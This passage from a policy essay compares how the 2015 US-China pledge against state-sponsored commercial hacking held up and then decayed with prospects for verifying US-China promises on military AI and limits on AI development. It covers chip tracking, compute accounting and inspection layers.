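Stealth probably explains only part of FireEye's numbers. In the example, the detection rate would have to drop from 60 percent to 6 percent to produce a 90 percent fall without any change in behaviour. If the rate only halved, actual intrusions must still have fallen by 80 percent. FireEye saw one group replace its tools after a public report exposed them in late 2014. But another group, which hacked chemical companies, changed nothing between mid-2014 and June 2016, and FireEye found no coordinated shift in methods.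 This evidence is limited because FireEye would have missed the groups that hid best.

Some hackers also moved to other targets. Segal cites a finding by the Russian security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. None of the compromises in FireEye's count was in Russia, so a group that switched to Russian targets would have dropped out of the count. A switch to targets in Japan or India should still have shown up, because the count included both countries.

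Scott Harold of the research organization RAND told The Cipher Brief that many observers suspected a "probably temporary" change of tactics. The Cipher Brief adds that China also used people on site to steal secrets, which the agreement did not cover.

Most likely, Chinese intrusions did fall, but by less than FireEye's chart suggests, and American pressure and Xi's crackdown both contributed. None of these counts measures how much of the remaining hacking was commercial theft.

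### A promise both sides wanted to keep

The 2024 nuclear statement is narrower than the 2015 agreement and has no known verification arrangement. It would also be harder to verify, because China's procedures for ordering a nuclear strike are among the most closely guarded secrets and leave no traces in the United States, whereas American investigators can look for traces of a hack on the victim's own computers.

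MacCarthy and Schonander suggest why this may not matter. They argue that each government decided independently to keep humans in control because it thought this was a good idea. The two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. A government has little reason to break a promise to do what it already wants to do, so the other side can accept the promise without inspections. MacCarthy and Schonander think later understandings on AI could take the same form.

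McGuire doubts that there will be many promises like the nuclear statement. He calls the statement sensible but considers nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" among the military uses that both governments would keep AI out of. He could accept the Brookings explanation of why the statement was easy, but he disagrees with Brookings about how many others are like it.

None of them compares the nuclear statement with the 2015 agreement, but the self-interest argument applies to both. If Xi was already shutting down his officers' private hacking, China would have kept that part of the 2015 promise whether or not anyone was checking, as with the nuclear statement. Other commercial hacking was useful to China, so the lack of checks mattered more there.

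Under the loosest of Bessent's versions, the Shenzhen understanding on military AI doesn't refute McGuire, because armed forces could still let AI choose targets and plan attacks as long as an officer was involved in major operations. The strictest version, with a human in every military decision, would mean giving up something useful. It would also bring back the problem of 2015, because an outside observer could see a missile land but couldn't tell whether anyone had weighed the decision to fire it.

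### Cheating on limits to AI development

A promise to slow or limit AI development would need much better checks, because each government would have a strong motive to break it. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, advised against signing any such promise before the May 2026 summit. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* supports this advice with two older treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage until Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

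The Soviet case is the relevant one for verification because Japan left its treaty openly. R Street argues that an AI treaty would be at least as hard to verify, because a research programme that obeys the treaty looks the same as one that breaks it, and AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage to measure.

Undetected cheating was also possible under the 2015 agreement, which R Street doesn't discuss, but it would have done less damage than under an AI agreement. The United States said it gave up nothing in the 2015 deal, so American companies were no worse off than before if China cheated. If the United States slowed its AI development and China secretly did not, the United States could lose its lead.

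Several researchers think AI does have something like tonnage, namely chips. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory, since finding secret data centres may be difficult. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, each chip's response times to signals from servers around the world could show roughly where it is, provided nobody extracts the secret key that identifies it.

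Data centres would also keep a register of the computations their chips run, because knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are used for. Inspectors would rerun samples of those computations on computers that both governments trust, to check that the register is accurate. The aim is to show that the registered work leaves too little computing time for a banned training run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of these, 360,000 are left, so a banned run that needs 5 million could not have taken place there that month. This calculation depends on knowing how many chips there are. FireEye had no comparable total for intrusions, so it knew how many it had found but not how many it had missed.

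The same example shows how a government might cheat. Fourteen data centres of that size, each hiding its 360,000 chip-hours, would together have just enough for a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart worry about such distributed training, and conclude that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites. They suggest restricting how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips, so that the group could be used to answer users' questions but not to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. The whole calculation would fail if the government had chips that inspectors didn't know about.

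Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine several methods so that a government would have to beat all of them. They describe six layers:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying by intelligence agencies

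With these, inspectors could eventually confirm which models, data and code a large data centre had used, and then test whether a model met agreed safety rules. This would be a big improvement on 2015, because the rule would cover computing work that leaves measurable traces, whereas the ban on theft depended on the thief's motive. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a country could meet a technical limit without reducing the danger the limit was meant to address. Better algorithms make this more likely, since they produce more capable models with the same number of chips.

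Their methods also cover only large-scale computing. They wouldn't reveal whether an officer had approved a strike that a small model recommended, so they offer little help in verifying the nuclear statement or the Shenzhen understanding. They are designed to verify limits on AI development, which neither government has yet promised.

Most of the verification hardware isn't ready either. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the chip features, data taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The technical tools still weren't ready to deploy as of 1 December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert. A pause in training agreed now would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. Researchers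 from both countries have begun to study the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how far the two governments could cooperate on verification.

McGuire says an AI safety agreement with China would be "impossible to verify" at present. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible but sets a lower standard: cheating must be detectable, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice. The 2015 agreement probably met that standard for crude, frequent hacking, which American companies could catch and Washington could punish, but it did not meet it for a careful theft from an aircraft maker.

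In 2015 the United States had only one of the six layers, its intelligence agencies, with help from private companies such as FireEye and CrowdStrike. Intelligence is also the only layer that Baker and colleagues describe as possibly feasible for one government acting alone. The inspections and monitoring devices would require Beijing to let foreigners, or equipment that foreigners had vetted, into Chinese data centres, and Washington to accept the same in American ones.

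## How the 2015 pledge fared as relations worsened, and what that suggests for AI

When Donald Trump first took office in January 2017, the promise on commercial theft was sixteen months old and seemed to be working. That April, CrowdStrike's Alperovitch told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese hacks of American companies had fallen by more than 90 percent in a year and a half. Some people who knew the agreement well doubted the decline would last. Silvers, the former Homeland Security official, called China's pledges "fragile" and said Beijing might reconsider if it felt cornered on other matters. Segal thought hacking would be an easy way for China to show its anger over trade, Taiwan or the South China Sea.

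### From renewal to accusation

Trump's first administration initially kept the agreement. Trump and Xi set up four new dialogues in April 2017, and the one on law enforcement and cybersecurity met on 4 October. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the results, *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, repeats the 2015 ban on theft almost word for word and says both sides will continue to implement it. The two sides also kept the hotline, but cybersecurity now shared the agenda with deportations, drugs and fugitives.

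A month later, the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. *A New Old Threat*, by Segal and Laskai, treats the case as one of the first signs that commercial hacking had returned after a "three-year hiatus".

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative made the hacking part of the case for a trade war. The office found that China was stealing from American companies' computer networks, pressing foreign companies to hand over technology, imposing unfair licensing terms on them, and directing investment abroad to acquire more technology. Washington put tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese imports in July and August, then on another $200 billion in September. China dismissed the findings and called the American measures "trade bullyism".

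By November, senior US officials were saying openly that China had broken its promise. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said on 1 November that the commitment had "obviously" not been kept. A week later Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, Bloomberg reported. According to MeriTalk, Joyce said he did not know "that a switch was flipped" and described a gradual change over the previous year.

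The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) followed on 20 November. It cites CrowdStrike, which saw Chinese state hacking increase in pace and volume, and FireEye, which said that dormant Chinese groups had become active again. Some of its other evidence is weaker. It emphasizes an October indictment of Chinese intelligence officers and their hackers for stealing the designs of an airliner engine, but that indictment covers at least five years, so some of the hacking must have come before the 2015 agreement.

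### Whether the deal was holding

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies came to a different conclusion in July 2018, three days after the first tariffs took effect. "Most people think it's holding," he said of the agreement in *CSIS' Lewis* (Mitchell, 2018). Lewis thought the agreement had largely succeeded in reducing state-sponsored theft for commercial gain, but that the trade war could destroy it.

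Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, also doubted that China had breached the agreement. Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, reports that the trade office's March findings contained only one specific post-2015 example, an indictment of a Chinese technology company. Painter said it would be a real concern if the administration could show that the Chinese state was responsible, and not just people "associated" with it. The State Department cited no violation and said only that it was monitoring China's behaviour.

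Lewis, Painter and the trade office applied different tests. Lewis compared Chinese hacking with what it had been before the agreement. Painter wanted proof that the government was behind a particular theft, as the agreement's wording requires. The trade office counted a much wider range of hacking. In his memorandum ordering the tariffs (Federal Register, 2018), Trump complained that hackers took negotiating positions and internal business communications, and that the theft served China's "military modernization" as well as its economy. The 2015 agreement did not forbid theft for military purposes.

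Joyce's position shows that a broken promise can still reduce hacking. Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* reports that he said "We think they are" when asked whether China was violating the agreement, but also said that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. One state-sponsored theft for a Chinese company's benefit is enough to break the promise, even if there were a hundred such thefts before the agreement. So Lewis could have been right that the deal was still restraining China while Joyce was right that China was violating it.

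### The December indictment

The most detailed public accusation came on 20 December 2018, when the Justice Department charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of a hacking group known as APT10. Prosecutors said the pair worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security. The group had allegedly broken into managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses, so one break-in could give the hackers access to many clients. The victims were in at least a dozen countries.

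Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that the alleged hacking violated China's commitment. On the same day, the secretaries of state and homeland security said only that the United States was "concerned that this activity violates" the 2015 commitments (Pompeo and Nielsen, 2018, *Joint Statement*). Rosenstein inferred the commercial purpose mainly from the victims, many of which worked in industries that Beijing had chosen for development (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). CrowdStrike had reasoned the same way in 2015. A trial might have tested the inference, but indicted Chinese hackers rarely come within reach of an American court, as Segal and Laskai point out.

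Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying said the US had fabricated the accusation "out of thin air" and that the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes groundless accusations on cybersecurity issue* (2018). Hua also accused the US of large-scale cyber espionage against foreign governments, companies and individuals.

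The ministry gave much the same answer in February 2020, after the United States indicted four members of the Chinese military for hacking Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. Xinhua's *China refutes US accusation of cyber theft* (2020) quotes a spokesperson denying that China's government or military had ever stolen trade secrets online. The 2015 ban applies less clearly to the Equifax hack, since an intelligence service has obvious uses for people's credit records.

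### The promises to other countries

In these denials, China disputed the facts but did not claim a right to steal for its companies. Claiming that right would have been awkward, because by then China had made the same promise to many other governments. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke 2021) reports that the wording agreed in Washington reappeared almost unchanged in the G20 leaders' statement two months later. Burke thinks the G20 would probably not have adopted it without the US–China agreement. China made a separate commitment to Britain in 2015 and, according to *Attribution of Chinese Cyber-Enabled Commercial Intellectual Property Theft* (Dreyfus and Brodtmann), reaffirmed the G20 commitment with Australia in 2017.

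The UK and Australia both cited these promises when they criticized China in December 2018. The UK government said APT10's campaign showed that "elements of the Chinese government" were not upholding the bilateral commitment. Foreign Secretary Jeremy Hunt told China that the hacking must stop, as Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported. The Australian Government's *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* was milder and called on all countries, including China, to keep their commitments.

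So the rule survived after China stopped complying with it. That made it easier for allies to accuse China together, though there is no sign that their accusations made China comply. The nuclear statement might spread in a similar way. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia and taking it to the United Nations, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

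### Why the promise decayed

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. The first is that China never meant to stop. It moved the work from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security, and hacking fell while they set up. The second is that China meant to comply for as long as relations with Washington made this worthwhile. The APT10 indictment is some evidence for the first, since prosecutors said the group was active from at least 2006 until 2018. If so, the ministry's hackers kept working while the agreement seemed to be succeeding.

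If some of China's restraint was real, Washington's loss of leverage is an obvious reason for it to have ended. In 2015 China could avoid sanctions by promising not to steal trade secrets. In 2018 it faced tariffs over four sets of practices, along with limits on its investments and telecommunications companies, and giving up hacking would not have removed these measures. Segal and Laskai think Chinese officials might have concluded that they had little to gain from the agreement.

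The tariffs can't have started the increase in Chinese hacking. CrowdStrike's chief technology officer said in September 2018 that the increase had been under way for a year and a half, which puts its start in early 2017, well before the first tariffs. China did have reason to expect a trade conflict by then, since Trump had threatened a 45 percent tariff during his campaign.

The official talks also lapsed. The ministers responsible for cybercrime had met three times by December 2016, and the October 2017 meeting was supposed to lead to another in 2018. By July 2018, Chinese officials were telling Lewis that senior Americans wanted to resume a cyber dialogue. If CrowdStrike's dates are right, hacking was already increasing while the two governments were still meeting, so the lapse probably didn't start the increase, but it did remove the best place to raise individual cases. Painter said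 Washington could formally notify China of violations, but as of July 2018 it had not publicly done so.

The change of US government is the explanation that best fits the dates. Burke suggests that Xi may have considered the agreement a personal commitment to Obama that expired when Trump took over, but a senior Chinese minister explicitly renewed it with Trump's officials in October 2017. More persuasively, Burke also notes that Trump's officials increasingly treated economic security as national security, which blurred the distinction that Obama had persuaded Xi to accept. If the US treats the strength of its industry as a national security matter, China can defend stealing industrial secrets on the same grounds.

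All of this happened within about two years, so nobody can say with much confidence how far each change contributed.

### The same strains on AI promises

AI talks have already lapsed once, when the two governments went two years without formally discussing AI risks after meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The gap began under Biden, who remained in office for eight months after Geneva without holding a second round. The dispute over export controls may have had more to do with the lapse than the change of administration did.

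The nuclear statement came during this gap and seems to have survived both the silence and Biden's departure. Sun was still calling it an existing consensus in May 2026. That is encouraging, but the statement required neither government to give up anything it wanted, so it has not been strained as the 2015 agreement was.

The incident channel is more vulnerable because it needs people to answer it. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, suggests that it may amount to Bessent and China's vice premier agreeing to pick up their phones in a crisis. If so, it could stop working when either leaves office. The AI dialogue also grew out of the trade talks, so both could end if the trade truce collapses in January 2027. In 2017, police and security ministries at least ran the cyber talks, and they had other business with each other.

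A change of government could damage the Shenzhen understanding even more, because it is known mainly from Bessent's television remarks. Trump's successor will take office in January 2029 and, unlike Sessions and his colleagues in 2017, would have no agreed text to renew. Trump's own views have not been steady either. Prescott notes that Trump told the United Nations in September that America would encourage AI and "not rein it in", two months before he spoke of minimum guardrails in Shenzhen.

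China has its own reasons to doubt American promises. If Lewis and Painter were right in July 2018, the United States imposed tariffs partly over a promise that China was mostly keeping. In August 2018, The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* warned that loud accusations could backfire if Beijing believed it had complied, and that China could resume hacking if it felt cheated. On AI, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone, and warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI and scientific exchange. Cai's concerns reflect distrust of American motives more than of American reliability, but an agreement would have to withstand both kinds of distrust.

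Americans distrust China at least as much. McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, and the later years of the 2015 agreement would support his claim.

### Copying American AI models

US officials already accuse China of stealing AI technology. One complaint is about distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. A Chinese company might open thousands of accounts with an American AI company, ask millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Bessent has called this intellectual property theft, Kevin Allison writes in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). McGuire blames Beijing for a campaign that includes distillation and smuggling American chips.

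The 2015 ban would cover distillation only if the Chinese government carried it out or knowingly supported it. Whether distillation is theft as the text describes it is also debatable, since the American company sells its model's answers to customers, though it may forbid them to train competing models on those answers. The commercial purpose of distillation is usually clear. With the aircraft maker's wing designs, the purpose was harder to establish than the theft.

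Hacking into an American laboratory and copying the model itself would be a much clearer case. Because a model's files are confidential, the 2015 wording would forbid a Chinese state agency from taking them for a Chinese AI company, but it would not forbid the army from taking them for its own use. Smuggling chips falls outside the ban because it does not involve stealing information by computer. The softer Item 11(6) on Beijing's list says companies should not use illegal methods for commercial gain, so it might cover distillation by a private company, but only if distillation is illegal.

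Neither Allison's account of Bessent's complaint nor McGuire's essay links the copying of models to the 2015 agreement. Washington could do so, but it would be relying on a promise that its own officials declared broken in 2018. It would also need to show that the Chinese state was involved, which Painter thought the trade office had failed to do.

### What analysts expected in September 2026

Before Xi's September visit to Washington, few analysts expected much on AI. The experts in Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) thought the two leaders were unlikely to agree to slow its development. The Atlantic Council's headline, *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), added "Don't count them out either."

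Allison predicted at most a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks, which was close to what the two governments announced. Eight years after defending the 2015 agreement, Lewis said that none of China's past commitments had "particularly come to fruition". He was discussing the summit in general and did not mention the cyber deal.

His CEPA colleague Elly Rostoum recalled that the two countries had reached a deal in the mid-2010s "to stop hacking each other", and said that whatever force it once had, if any, was pretty much gone. The deal was narrower than that, but her judgement of its current force is hard to dispute. Prescott was the harshest about the summit itself, writing afterwards that it might be remembered as a "fatal blunder" if a serious AI accident happened before governments had acted.

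### A few good years

An agreement can be worth making even if it fails after a few years. The EastWest Institute's *The China-U.S. Cyber Spying Deal* (2016) credits the 2015 agreement with calming a dispute that had halted official cyber talks since the 2014 indictment. Within about a year, the two governments had also convened experts on norms, set up the hotline and held a joint tabletop exercise.

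The fall in theft may also have been worth a great deal. Segal and Laskai cite an estimate that intellectual property theft of all kinds cost the United States more than $300 billion a year, with China responsible for at least half. If a tenth of China's share, or $15 billion a year, came from the hacking that the agreement banned, halving that loss for three years would have saved more than $22 billion, even if all the hacking then resumed. The inputs are guesses, but even a much smaller saving would have justified the agreement because, as Painter points out, the United States "didn't give up anything" to get the promise.

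This reasoning carries over well to AI promises that require little of either country. An incident channel that lasts three years is useful if an accident happens in the second year. The reasoning applies less well to model theft, because one successful break-in gives a hacker the whole model, and cutting break-ins by 90 percent may not prevent that. The stolen model would lose much of its value as newer ones appeared, though.

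A few years of compliance could matter more for limits on AI development than it did for the 2015 pledge, if researchers used the time to make the technology safer. But the United States would be giving something up this time, and it would need to find out quickly if China stopped complying. After 2015, American officials took about a year from the first reports of renewed hacking to say publicly that China had broken the pledge.
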